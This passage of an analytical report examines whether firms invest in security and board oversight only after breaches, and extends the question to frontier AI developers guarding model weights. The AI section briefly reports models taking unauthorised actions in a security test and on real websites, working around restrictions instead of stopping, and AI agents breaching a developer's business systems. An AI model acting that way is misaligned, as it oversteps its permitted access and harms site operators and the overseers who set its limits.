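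The study counts products rather than dollars, so it would show no change at a firm that replaced a $50,000 product with a $1 million one or hired 20 analysts. Because it compares only two dates, it also misses any product that a firm bought in 2020 and dropped in 2021. The sample includes only attacks that became public. Some of the peers may have kept their own attacks quiet, which would make the extra gain look too small. But victims whose attacks became public probably faced more pressure to spend than those who could hide them.

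### Who firms hire

Job advertisements give a more frequent record than product lists. Bana and colleagues used about 200 million US advertisements from 2010 to 2020 to compare 1,435 firms that had a breach with almost 88,000 that never did. They looked at the six months before and after each firm's first breach.

After a breach, the chance that a firm advertised at least one security job in a given month rose by 2.1 percentage points, compared with firms that had no breach. The chance that it advertised for lawyers or publicists rose by the same amount. Bana and colleagues treat the security jobs as substantive and the legal and publicity jobs as relatively symbolic. They describe the effect on security hiring as small, though job advertisements leave out any work that firms gave to contractors.

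The breached firms' advertisements for security jobs rose by 31%, but their advertisements for all jobs rose by 26%, so most of the apparent increase in security hiring was part of general growth. Here too, a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the effect of a breach.

The chance that a breached firm advertised a security job rose by 1.3 percentage points in the first three months and 3.4 points in the next three. Firms looked for security analysts and people to run databases and networks, but not people to design networks. Bana and colleagues take this as a sign that firms were trying to detect attacks more than prevent them. The main comparison ends after six months, so it can't show whether the increase lasted.

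The type of breach also mattered. After hacking or card fraud, the chance of advertising a security job rose by 3.6 percentage points. After the loss of paper records or portable devices, it didn't rise. We would expect this if firms were learning from breaches, because a firm finds out little about its risk of being hacked when it loses a box of files. But firms didn't look for more lawyers or publicists after these losses either, so they may have faced little outside pressure to respond.

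The shift towards security staff after widely reported breaches is clearer evidence that firms respond to pressure, because the size of a breach explains little of the coverage it gets. Among breaches of up to a million records, the correlation between the number of records and media attention was only about 0.09. Suppose two firms each lose 50,000 records in similar ways, and only one makes the news. If that firm hires more security staff, it probably isn't because it learned more from the breach. But coverage might depend on something else that matters, such as how sensitive the data were.

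Almost all of the measured response came from service industries, which often hold sensitive customer data. Firms that produce goods showed no clear response, but they made up only about 4% of the breached firms, so the estimate for them is very imprecise.

### Higher totals and cuts elsewhere

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Data Breach on IT Investment*, matched breached firms with similar ones and compared how their IT investment changed. The breached firms raised their IT investment intensity, roughly what a firm invests in IT for its size, but made fewer new IT investments. They suggest this is because firms try to learn from failure but also become cautious about anything new when threatened. Firms with a strong quality culture raised their IT investment more, and firms that valued innovation cut back less on new investments.

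A jump in the total can therefore understate how much a firm has changed its priorities. Suppose a firm spends $100 million a year on IT, including $30 million on new projects. After a breach, it raises the total to $110 million and cuts new projects to $20 million. The total has risen by $10 million, but spending on existing systems has risen by $20 million. Some of that increase may go on security and some on ordinary maintenance, and a study of IT spending can't separate the two.

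The money for added security may also come from research budgets. Singh, Rana and colleagues (2025) studied 355 listed US firms from 2004 to 2024 and found that research and development spending fell by 2 to 3 percentage points of sales in the years after a firm disclosed a breach. Average research and development spending was 11% of sales, so the cut would be roughly a fifth to a quarter. They suggest that firms cut long-term, risky spending to reassure investors. The fall was larger at high-technology firms and firms that spend heavily on marketing.

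A typical breach is unlikely to cause a cut that large, since most breaches seem to cost firms little. The ratio can also fall without any cut, if sales grow faster than research spending. But if even part of the effect is real, breached firms fund their response partly by giving up new products. Anyone who says they should have spent the money on security earlier would have to count those lost products too.

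Hospitals have received more attention than most industries because they must report large breaches to the US government. In *Do hospital data breaches affect health information technology investment?*, Lee, Kim and Choi used data from 2017 to 2019 and found that breaches were associated with 66% more employed IT staff and 57% more outsourced IT staff, but found no link with spending on IT operations or equipment. A hospital with two-thirds more IT staff would normally spend more on IT, which suggests that at least one of the measures is unreliable.

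Lee and colleagues also didn't compare the same hospitals before and after a breach, so the extra staff may already have been there when the breach happened. The breached hospitals had about twice as many beds as the others, and matching on size and finances can only partly correct for such differences.

Hospital breaches were associated with a 64% increase in yearly spending on advertising, which does nothing to keep intruders out, according to a 2019 research digest from AJMC, a journal on managed care. *Vendor selection in the wake of data breaches* (2024) finds that breaches affect hospitals' choice of vendors only in the short term, and that the effect depends on the size of the breach. This is similar to how the homeowners dropped their flood insurance a few years after a flood, although a hospital that has already changed vendors may have no reason to change again.

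### How often spending rises at all

A British government survey suggests that most firms don't increase security spending after a breach, although the executives in the Maryland interviews said that extra money commonly follows one. *Organizational Learning from Cybersecurity Performance* (Shaikh and Siponen, 2023) used the survey answers of 722 organisations about their most disruptive breach or attack of the past year. Only 4.2%, about 30 of them, said they had increased security spending to prevent another one.

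The cost of the breaches helps reconcile the two findings. The typical breach in the survey cost roughly £1,000, and many of the organisations were small. A firm that loses £1,000 has little reason to raise its budget, and may be able to fix the problem by changing a password or a setting. The survey also covered only the past year, which may be too short a time for a budget to change.

Shaikh and Siponen found that firms were more likely to increase spending after a more expensive breach. This is consistent with rational learning, because a firm can learn from a large loss that it had underestimated what breaches cost. It is also consistent with outside pressure, since customers and regulators often hear about expensive breaches.

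Shaikh and Siponen also looked at who discovered the breach. A firm that finds an intruder itself knows that its monitoring works, while a firm that hears about the intruder from its bank or a customer has learned that it doesn't. They sorted costs into 12 bands and found that the odds of higher spending rose by about 70% with each higher band when an outsider had discovered the breach, but by only about 12% when the firm had.

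This result could help explain the response at Target, Capital One and SolarWinds, which all learned of their breaches from outsiders. But it is based on only about 30 firms that raised their spending. By the usual two-sided test, a difference this large would appear about 9% of the time even if the source of discovery had no effect. The evidence for the effect of cost is stronger.

### Whether earlier spending works

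The neglect view assumes that the measures firms buy after a breach would have helped before it. This is hard to show because firms with more security often have more breaches, as Angst and colleagues found in hospitals. Many firms buy protection only after an attack, so if a survey doesn't record which came first, security spending can seem to cause breaches.

Gandal, Moore and colleagues got around this problem in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, using an official survey of Israeli firms. In their data, too, firms that took more precautions had more incidents. But the Israeli government had published security guidance in June 2017, and firms reported in the survey whether they had followed it. The guidance came out about two years before the period covered by the incident reports, so most firms that followed it had probably taken their precautions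 before the incidents they reported.

Of the 993 firms that knew about the guidance, those that had fully followed it took an average of 15.8 of the 20 precautions in the survey, and 42% of them had dealt with an incident in the past year. The others took an average of 14.7 precautions, and 49% had dealt with an incident. If the extra 1.1 precautions explain the whole gap of seven percentage points, each one lowers the share of firms with an incident by about six points. After adjusting for size, industry and other differences, Gandal and colleagues estimate a reduction of 4.7 points per precaution.

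They also studied six basic precautions:

- strong passwords
- prompt software updates
- two-factor login
- detection of malicious software
- systems that the manufacturer still supports
- encryption.

Only 37% of the firms took all six. The firms most at risk were large, had high revenues, sold online and used cloud services. For them, taking all six cut the estimated chance of an incident in a year from 80% to 42%.

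The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from an even larger fall to a slight rise. It also assumes that following the guidance affected incidents only through the precautions firms took. Firms that read 140 pages of government guidance may be more careful in other ways too, which would make the precautions look more effective than they are. Gandal and colleagues note that some firms may have followed the guidance only after an incident, which would have the opposite effect.

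Kwon and Johnson (2014) compared security spending before and after a breach in the health-care sector. According to Gandal and colleagues, hospitals that invested before a breach were less likely to have one later. Hajizada and colleagues add that early spending was more cost-effective. These findings suggest that firms do worse by waiting, but hospitals that spend early may simply be better run. Hospitals that spend only after a breach may also have been at greater risk from the start, since they had already attracted at least one attacker.

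Even if early spending works, it can cost more than it saves. The Israeli survey counted failed attacks as incidents, and only about a tenth of the firms that had dealt with an incident reported any harm. If that share stays the same, cutting incidents by 38 percentage points cuts harmful ones by about four. Romanosky's American figures put the cost of a harmful incident at a median of $170,000 and an average of $6 million. The reduction would therefore save a firm about $6,500 a year based on the median, or about $230,000 based on the average. The average is the right figure for expected loss, but a few enormous incidents account for most of it. A finance chief who judged the six precautions by the incidents the firm had seen could easily conclude that they weren't worth buying.

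## How boards changed their oversight after breaches

A board can overrule a finance chief who undervalues security, but only if it knows there is a problem. Directors meet a few times a year and rely mostly on what managers tell them. After a breach, companies often change who briefs the board on security, which directors receive the briefings and what executives earn bonuses for.

### How oversight affects the budget

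A CISO often reports to the chief information officer, who also has to deliver new systems on time. A request for security money then competes with the boss's own projects before the finance chief sees it. Warnings also get lost on the way to the board. Suppose each manager passes on 70% of the serious warnings they receive. If warnings go through the CISO and two other managers, the board hears about a third of them. If the CISO briefs the board directly, it hears 70%. Some filtering is necessary, though, because no board could consider thousands of unfixed flaws.

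Who hears the briefing also matters. Many boards give this job to the audit committee, whose members know about accounting. In one survey, 577 directors of US public companies rated their boards less effective at cybersecurity than at any of 18 other responsibilities (cited in *Inexpert Supervision*, a field study of boards).

Executives' pay can discourage them from fixing a security flaw even when everybody knows about it. Suppose an executive would lose $100,000 of their bonus if a product were late, and $1 million in pay after a major breach. Delaying the launch to fix a flaw would cut the chance of a breach from 3% to 1%. That would save the executive only $20,000 on average, less than the lost bonus, so the product goes out on time. If a breach would cost the company $200 million, the same delay would save it $4 million on average. A bonus for fixing serious flaws by a deadline could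 align the executive's interests with the company's, but a badly designed one would reward people for fixing many trivial flaws.

### The usual reforms

Target hired its first CISO after its breach, Equifax's new CISO reported to the chief executive, and SolarWinds set up a board committee. These changes are typical of breached companies. *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks* (Kamiya, Kang and colleagues, 2021) compared US firms that had lost customers' financial information with firms in the same industry that hadn't been attacked. The firms were matched on size, debt and share performance, among other things, and followed from three years before the attack to three years after. The attacks were drawn from a sample of 307 attacks on 224 firms between 2005 and 2017.

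| Change after an attack, compared with similar firms | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Board or a committee explicitly monitors risk across the firm | +19.0 |
| A particular committee does so | +16.6 |
| A committee has "risk" in its name | +13.6 |
| Bonus as a share of the chief executive's pay | −5.0 |
| Stock options as a share of pay | −6.6 |
| Restricted stock as a share of pay | +10.4 |

The first effect grew from 16 points in the year of the attack to 29 points two years later, whereas flood insurance purchases fall back after the first year. But keeping a committee costs a company almost nothing, and the company might have to explain why it abolished one.

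Boards replaced stock options with restricted stock, but the chief executives' total pay didn't change measurably. Options pay off if the share price rises and their value can't fall below zero, so they encourage risk-taking. Restricted stock loses value when the price falls. The change gave chief executives less reason to take risks in general, but no specific reason to fix security flaws.

Kamiya and colleagues found that firms that already had a risk committee were less likely to be attacked, even after controlling for size, profitability and industry. This suggests that victims had weaker oversight than their peers, although the ransomware victims in Hajizada and colleagues' study had bought about as many security products as their peers had. The committees themselves may not have prevented attacks, since a firm that sets one up is probably careful in other ways.

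The members of a new committee may know little about security. Harvard Business Review (2026) cites a study of 239 directors on cybersecurity committees at 62 firms. One had a formal education in the subject, five had completed training or certification, and 16 had relevant practical experience. Breached firms are also more likely to write IT oversight into their audit committees' charters, according to the American Accounting Association, but this change requires no expertise.

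### What companies must disclose

In July 2023 the SEC adopted rules that make some of this visible to investors. A public company must report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. The US Attorney General can delay the report to protect national security or public safety. In its annual report, the company must also describe how it manages cybersecurity risk, how the board oversees it, and what part managers play.

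The SEC had also proposed requiring companies to name any directors with cybersecurity expertise, as they already do for financial expertise. It dropped this requirement after objections, accepting that directors with general experience of risk can often oversee security well. The requirement would have embarrassed many companies. In a random sample of 1,000 companies' filings, *Inexpert Supervision* found that fewer than 15% disclosed a director with cybersecurity expertise, while every company disclosed a financial expert.

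These rules don't set a minimum budget or require any particular committee. They could still affect spending, because a company that has to describe its oversight every year may not want to admit having none. A company can also satisfy the rules with a vague description, and the collapse of the SEC's case against SolarWinds gave companies another reason to be vague.

Some evidence suggests that companies' disclosures about cyber risk do inform investors. In *Is Cybersecurity Risk Factor Disclosure Informative?*, Chen, Henry and Jiang (2022) compared 279 annual reports from breached firms with reports from similar unbreached firms. Both groups wrote more about cyber risk over time, but breached firms added more than the others only when the breach was severe. They added even more when the media were paying attention, so outside pressure probably played a part. Chen and colleagues also found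 some evidence that firms that expanded their disclosures had fewer repeat breaches. They suggest that the disclosures may deter attackers, but the firms that wrote more may instead have fixed more security problems.

In April 2026 five banking and securities trade groups asked the SEC to rescind or considerably narrow the requirements for both incident reports and yearly descriptions (SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026)). They object that no other risk has its own detailed disclosure requirement, according to the legal blog freewritings.law. The SEC doesn't appear to have granted the request so far, but it has become less aggressive about enforcement and now concentrates on serious misstatements that harm investors, according to Tannenbaum and colleagues.

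Outsiders may also find it harder to see whether pay depends on security. In 2026 the SEC proposed that companies disclose the pay of fewer senior officers, and in less detail (Law360's *SEC Finally Issues Proposal To Limit Exec Pay Disclosures*).

### Suits against directors

Shareholders can also sue directors on the company's behalf for failing to oversee security. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where the courts have made such suits very hard to win. Under a standard that dates from a 1996 case about the health-care company Caremark, shareholders must prove bad faith, not just negligence. This means showing that the directors either made no real attempt to set up a system for reporting problems to them or knowingly ignored its warnings.

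The hotel company Marriott bought a rival, Starwood, in 2016. Two years later it discovered that intruders had been in Starwood's reservation system since 2014, with access to the records of hundreds of millions of guests. Shareholders sued, arguing that the directors should have checked Starwood's security before the purchase and fixed its weaknesses afterwards. Delaware's Court of Chancery dismissed the suit in October 2021. It ruled that the shareholders had waited too long to sue over the purchase. It also found that after the purchase, managers had regularly briefed the directors on cyber risk and the company had hired outside consultants, so the directors had not acted in bad faith, even if their efforts were inadequate.

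The suit against SolarWinds' directors seemed stronger. According to the shareholders, the full board heard nothing about cybersecurity for more than two years before the attack became known, and the responsible committee had received only one briefing. The same court dismissed the case in September 2022, and Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the decision the next year. The directors had assigned cybersecurity oversight to committees, so there was a system, even if it worked badly. The shareholders hadn't shown that the directors knew of warnings and ignored them, or that they had let the company break the law. The judge doubted that directors should be liable for harm done by outside criminals when the company had broken no law.

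This standard gives boards a good reason to create a committee and schedule briefings, but much less reason to make sure the briefings are useful. Asking difficult questions may even increase the legal risk, because a court could later expect the board to have acted on any warnings in the answers. On the other hand, judges are reluctant to punish directors with hindsight, and people might refuse to join boards if every serious breach could cost them their savings.

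The suits still put some pressure on companies. Tannenbaum and colleagues note that lawyers file them quickly after an incident, and defending one takes time and money even if the directors win.

### Whether expert directors ask better questions

*Inexpert Supervision* draws on interviews with 20 directors and 18 security executives and consultants. Directors without security expertise often worked hard at oversight, but they tended to keep their questions general, asking "How are we doing?" or whether an attack in the news could happen to their company. Many relied on the CISO to explain both the risks and how the board should oversee them. The CISO therefore largely decided how the board would examine the CISO's own work, and could leave out bad news without the directors noticing.

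One director with a technical background asked for an independent review of a company's security. When the other directors asked what the worry was, the director answered, "I don't know what to be worried about if I don't know." The company's CISO later said that the review wouldn't have happened without this director, and that it had led to better ways of measuring and improving security. At another company, a director without expertise met the security executives every two months for what the chief information officer described as three to four hours of training.

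All five expert directors who discussed the matter, and 12 of 13 executives and consultants, said that expertise substantially affects the questions directors ask. Only three of 13 non-expert directors agreed. The experts have an interest in saying so, since companies would hire people like them. But directors who can't tell a good answer from a bad one are also poorly placed to judge whether they need help. The study's main limitation is that it covers what directors do, not whether their companies suffer fewer breaches.

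### Whether expert directors prevent breaches

*Corporate Cybersecurity Governance* covers 3,811 US public companies from 2010 to 2021 and 428 cybersecurity incidents that they disclosed. It measures board expertise mainly by the share of directors with an IT-related degree. Companies with more such directors had fewer incidents involving phishing (tricking people into giving up information), incorrect security settings or unauthorised access. However, they had no fewer incidents in total, and no fewer involving malicious software.

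The study reports its three positive results as statistically significant, but they look fragile because IT-educated directors were extremely rare, making up about 0.1% of the average board. One such director on a board of nine is 11%, so only about 1% of the observations, or 200 out of 22,106 company-years, can have included one. At average rates, 200 company-years would bring fewer than two incidents of the three kinds combined. Before adjustment for company size and other differences, the estimates imply that companies with an IT-educated director had roughly none, which would happen by chance about one time in six. Standard statistical tests can also be misleading with so few cases.

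The study also finds that companies add IT-educated directors after a breach, but the effect is tiny. Over the following two or three years, each breach is associated with about 0.001 extra directors, or one for every 1,000 breaches. Even if the figure is a share of the board rather than a number of directors, it comes to about one for every 110 breaches. Companies that added such directors disclosed fewer breaches later, but there must have been very few such companies, so hardly any firms can have learned from a breach in this way.

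The measure of expertise is also narrow. It would include a director with a 40-year-old computing degree but exclude one who studied history and then ran a security company. In *The influence of CEO and board information technology expertise*, Li, Krause and Withers (2026) instead looked at whether the chief executive had worked in IT and whether directors also sat on technology companies' boards. They studied Fortune 500 companies from 2009 to 2018 and found that both reduced the likelihood of a breach at larger firms, compared with smaller ones. A director with the right experience may therefore be more useful at a company with complicated systems.

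Studies like these count the breaches that companies disclose, and that number depends on detection as well as security. Suppose intruders get into a company ten times in a decade, and it detects and discloses four of the intrusions. A new director then persuades it to improve both its defences and its monitoring. In the next decade there are eight intrusions, and the company detects and discloses six. Its disclosed breaches have risen by half even though it has become safer. A company could also disclose fewer breaches because it had stopped looking for intrusions.

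The size of breaches could help separate the two, since a company that detects intruders sooner should lose fewer records each time. *Corporate Cybersecurity Governance* finds that companies with more IT-educated directors lost fewer records. But it counts a year without a disclosed breach as a year with no lost records, so the result partly repeats the finding about the number of incidents. A better test would include only breached companies and compare how long intruders went unnoticed.

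The study found no sign that IT-educated directors led companies to spend more. But companies rarely publish their IT spending, so the study used total selling and administrative costs instead, a figure that would hide even a large rise in the security budget. Even without a bigger budget, a director could plausibly improve security by asking why staff hadn't installed software the company already owned.

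### What a change in oversight reveals

A change in oversight can be better evidence of an earlier failing than a jump in spending, because delaying the change is hard to defend. Suppose regular meetings between the CISO and a board committee cost $100,000 a year in people's time. If a breach would cost the company $200 million, the meetings cover their cost if they cut the yearly chance of a breach by 0.05 percentage points. The company doesn't need to know where an attack will come before starting them. It can also stop them if they prove useless, so it gains little by waiting, unlike the firm that would have to pay $1 million for consultants.

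Kamiya and colleagues model a company that already understands its cyber risk and has chosen the best level of it. If such a company has no trouble raising money, a successful attack gives it no reason to change its policies. Real companies do change their policies after attacks, so Kamiya and colleagues conclude that companies learn from attacks that the risk is worse than they had thought. A board may learn that attacks are more frequent or more expensive than it had assumed, which needn't be anyone's fault. But if it learns that nobody had been telling it about serious flaws, it could have found that out earlier by asking.

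A board under pressure after a breach has good reason to make an easy change whether or not it will help. It can create a committee in an afternoon and announce it the next day, while a new network takes years. The evidence that committees and expert directors prevent breaches is also weak, so a company wasn't necessarily negligent to go without them. Some reforms also have less obvious drawbacks. A board seat given to a security expert can't go to a lawyer or an engineer, and a CISO with the power to delay products will sometimes delay them for no good reason.

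Norms have also changed. The National Association of Corporate Directors' *Director's Handbook on Cyber-Risk Oversight* (2026) includes guidance on how boards should work with CISOs and what they should measure. A company that ignores such advice now has less excuse than one that had no CISO in 2013.

The most convincing changes repair a documented fault in how the company handled warnings. At Equifax, clearer lines of responsibility addressed the fault behind the missed repair deadline. At SolarWinds, the VPN warning had reached Brown but got no further, so giving the security chief more authority is more convincing than creating the new committee. Better information may not be enough to improve a board's oversight, because the OCC found that Capital One's directors hadn't always acted on the auditors' concerns.

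## Whether frontier AI developers also wait for a loss

A few frontier AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models. Their most valuable files are the model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up a model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on suitable hardware, and the developer can't cancel them the way a bank cancels a stolen card number. If these developers behave like Target or Equifax, their biggest security improvements will come after a theft, too late to protect the stolen model.

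### Why they might wait

Frontier developers compete on speed. Dario Amodei, who runs Claude's developer, Anthropic, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can drive a "race to the bottom" that makes AI's risks worse. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Anthropic also told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it managed to use its models to build better ones. A security chief who asks to delay a training run is asking the company to risk falling behind.

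Much of the harm from stolen model weights would also fall on others. A thief could use them to attack hospitals or banks that had never dealt with the developer. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The victims would bear whatever the company and its insurers couldn't pay, so a company that counted only its own losses would spend too little on security.

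Anthropic has a legal reason to consider other people's losses as well as its own. It is a public benefit corporation, which has to balance its shareholders' interests against those of the people its conduct affects, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). But under Delaware law only shareholders can enforce this duty, so a hospital attacked with a stolen model could not.

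### Why they might not

Developers promised to protect their weights before anyone had reported a major theft. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, told the White House they would invest in safeguards for unreleased weights. Anthropic then published a "responsible scaling policy", which ties security measures to what a model can do. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the measures become stricter as models reach set levels of risk.

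A policy like this can raise spending sharply without a breach. If a new model could do four times as much harm in the wrong hands, the Gordon-Loeb formula used earlier implies that the developer should roughly double an already large security budget, even if the old budget was right for the old model.

Developers also don't need to suffer a theft themselves to know that spies want their technology. In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, of stealing AI secrets to benefit China, according to the US Department of Justice. The stolen files described chips and computing systems, not model weights. By waiting, a developer could still learn which route an attacker will take, as in Böhme and Moore's model, but Böhme and Moore assume the firm can easily survive the loss.

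Nolan reports that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%. If thieves stole Anthropic's model weights and the company then sharply increased its security spending, it could hardly explain the increase by saying it had discovered a danger it hadn't suspected.

Companies can rewrite their promises, though. Anthropic had promised to stop development if its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to control them, but in early 2026 it replaced that promise with nonbinding plans. SaferAI, an organisation that rates developers' safety policies, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 and put the company in the "weak" category, alongside OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

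### Which came first

| Measure | When | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back its first Claude model for about six months | 2022 | No known incident |
| Anthropic strengthens protection of its weights | May 2025 | No known theft; a more capable model was about to launch |
| OpenAI's tighter internal controls become public | July 2025 | A 2023 intrusion, and a rival's new model in January 2025 |
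| OpenAI and Anthropic pause some training | Summer 2026 | Incidents involving their own models |
| Anthropic suspends live internet access for internal evaluations | October 2026 | Its models' unintended actions on real websites |
| OpenAI dismisses an engineer | October 2026 | A hidden recorder in a meeting room |
| Anthropic shuts off outside researchers' access | October 2026 | Their intrusion into its business systems |
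| Anthropic delays training its next model | November 2026 | No incident, according to Amodei |

Counting the rows would be misleading because developers have good reason to publicise their precautions and may keep an intrusion quiet if the law lets them. The measures also vary greatly in size, from one dismissal to a six-week delay.

The public order of events can be misleading, as it was when OpenAI was hacked. In early 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work and copied details of its technology, according to the New York Times's *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets* (2024). The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. Executives told the staff and the board that April. They didn't tell the public or the FBI, because the hacker had taken no customer data and seemed to be a private individual. When OpenAI made its promise to the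 White House three months later, it therefore seemed to be acting before any loss. The public learned of the breach a year after that.

After the intrusion, OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote to the board that the company was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. Like the warning from Sony's auditors, his was too general to prove much, but it did reach the people who approve the budget.

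The Financial Times's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* (2025) reports that OpenAI had already started tightening security but sped up after January 2025, when the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a competing model. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of training on answers from OpenAI's models. By mid-2025, OpenAI had limited which employees could discuss new projects, moved some technology to computers without internet access, installed fingerprint scanners, and begun to block outgoing internet connections unless someone approved them.

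The incident came before the new controls, but they were not well suited to preventing another like it. A rival can collect a model's answers through the ordinary public service, which fingerprint scanners do not prevent. The limits on who could discuss a project were better suited to preventing an intrusion like the one in 2023, since they would leave less to steal from a forum. DeepSeek's model may have mattered mainly because it showed OpenAI how much it could lose to a fast-moving rival.

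Anthropic's May 2025 measures are better evidence of acting early. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced more than 100 security controls together with the company's new model, Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had not established that the model was dangerous enough to require them, but couldn't rule it out. One control required two people to approve access to the weights. Another allowed only approved programs to run, a control that Target had rushed to introduce on its tills after its breach.

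Anthropic also limited how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights. If a model's weights take up two terabytes, a thief could copy them in under six hours at 100 megabytes a second, but would need 23 days at one megabyte a second. The limit gives the security team time to notice the theft, but it only helps if somebody acts on the alerts.

Anthropic aimed the new standard mainly at criminals and other attackers without state backing. About a week before the launch, it narrowed the standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. A critic could fairly suspect that Anthropic weakened the standard because it couldn't meet the original in time. Even so, Anthropic took costly measures before any known theft, which none of the four breached companies did on a comparable scale.

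### The incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, both companies paused some training after their own models misbehaved. Nolan (2026) wrote in September that Anthropic had paused work on unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government security test. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August.

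On 9 October Anthropic disclosed more cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, and in most cases had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic then suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

This looks much like the pattern at the breached companies. Disconnecting a test from the internet costs little money, and the July incidents were a warning more than two months earlier. Anthropic may have restricted some tests sooner, and disconnecting tests has the real drawback of making them less realistic. But it's hard to see what the company learned in October that made a general suspension sensible then and not in August.

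None of these incidents involved stolen weights, but they are relevant to weight security because a model that can break into other companies' systems might also be able to attack its developer's. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that misaligned models used inside the company could "introduce vulnerabilities into our systems".

In OpenAI's next incident, the company found a recording device plugged into the back of a television in an executive meeting room on 30 September, according to Radar Digital's *FBI arrests OpenAI engineer over listening device in executive room* (2026). The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October. Officials say the aim was to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology (ABC News, *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, 2026). The engineer has pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI saw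 no sign that anyone had accessed its model weights.

*FBI arrests OpenAI engineer accused of planting hidden recording device in office* (Baig, 2026) reports that OpenAI used its own AI models to trace the device, concluded that the engineer had planted it only days earlier, and went to the FBI. If that is right, OpenAI noticed the device far sooner than Equifax or Capital One noticed their breaches. OpenAI's response dealt with one person, so it is poor evidence of how the company sets its security budget. But the case suggests that a security standard should cover insiders.

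Later that month Cathedral, a security startup, said its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. They got in through third-party software (Abdullahi (2026), in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*) and reached sales, personnel and IT systems (Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). The data there included meeting notes, pay details and internal messages. Anthropic said it had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, shut off access that day, and lost no model weights or source code (AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026)).

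Cathedral has an interest in making the intrusion sound serious, and Anthropic has an interest in making it sound minor. At Target, thieves who entered through a supplier reached the tills. The barrier between Anthropic's business systems and its weights didn't fail this way, but Cathedral's agents may not have tried to cross it, so this is weak evidence that it would stop a thief.

Anthropic also learned of a way into its systems from the intrusion, without suffering a serious theft. Any developer can learn of such weaknesses by hiring people to attack its systems, so it has less excuse for waiting than the firm in the consulting example, which could learn only from its own losses or other firms' reports.

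### A delay without an incident

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted the time mainly to protect its model weights better and to improve the model's alignment, or how reliably a model does what its developer intends. Amodei wrote that the delay "was not due to any safety or security incidents" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

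The delay followed four months of incidents, including an intrusion into Anthropic's own systems a few weeks earlier, but the order of events can't settle whether they influenced the decision. The denial is specific, and a false statement could lead to a fraud suit because Anthropic had just sold shares to the public. The most plausible reading may be that no single incident caused the delay, but that the summer's incidents together made everyone at the company more willing to accept a delay.

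Amodei also wrote that the next generation of models required better security than Anthropic had at the time. The company needed to stop and wait, which means its security wasn't keeping up with its research. This needn't be an admission of neglect, because the old protection could have been adequate for the old models.

The delay went further than the prospectus had suggested a month earlier. Mowshowitz had read the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did. But acting alone can have commercial benefits. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that many recruits join Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and that rivals then take more interest in those practices. If so, better hiring offsets part of what the company loses by delaying. In the same essay, Anthropic also asked Congress for new rules, and its own sacrifice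 makes that request more persuasive.

### What lost time costs

Security takes a frontier developer's time as well as its money, and losing the time may well hurt it more. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion of it. An extra $1 billion a year for security would be less than 1% of what was left, although the company has also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing.

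Gordon and Loeb's model leaves out time, but it's easy to add. Let d be the number of weeks a developer delays a model to improve its security, and c the cost of each week. The probability S that an attack succeeds now falls with d as well as with spending, and the developer should keep waiting until

−(∂S/∂d) × L = c,

where the last week of delay reduces the expected loss by exactly what the week costs.

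Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1.3 billion a week. Suppose that delaying a new model for six weeks to improve security, and selling an older one in the meantime, costs the company 10% of its revenue over that period, or about $780 million. If a theft would cost the company $20 billion, the delay is worthwhile for it only if it cuts the chance of a theft by at least about four percentage points. If a theft would also cost outsiders $180 billion, a cut of about 0.4 points is enough to make the delay worthwhile for society as a whole. All of these figures except revenue are hypothetical, but they show that a delay can be worthwhile for society and not for the company, which is the same difference between social and private underinvestment that arises with security spending.

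We can also compare delay and theft by lead time alone. Amodei writes that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a theft would wipe out a six-month lead, a six-week delay saves more lead time than it uses only if it cuts the chance of theft by more than 23 percentage points. For a 12-month lead, the cut must exceed about 12 points. Cuts that large would be hard to achieve for one model, but better protection also covers later models, so each model needs a smaller cut.

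American companies are racing each other, so one that waits alone falls behind, which a shared rule could prevent. If Anthropic is three months ahead of a rival and waits six weeks, it loses half its lead unless the rival waits too. Amodei wants a law that requires companies to assess risks, including security risks, whenever they begin training a new frontier model. Like the minimum spending in Hastings and Sethumadhavan's simulation, such a rule would stop careful companies from falling behind careless ones.

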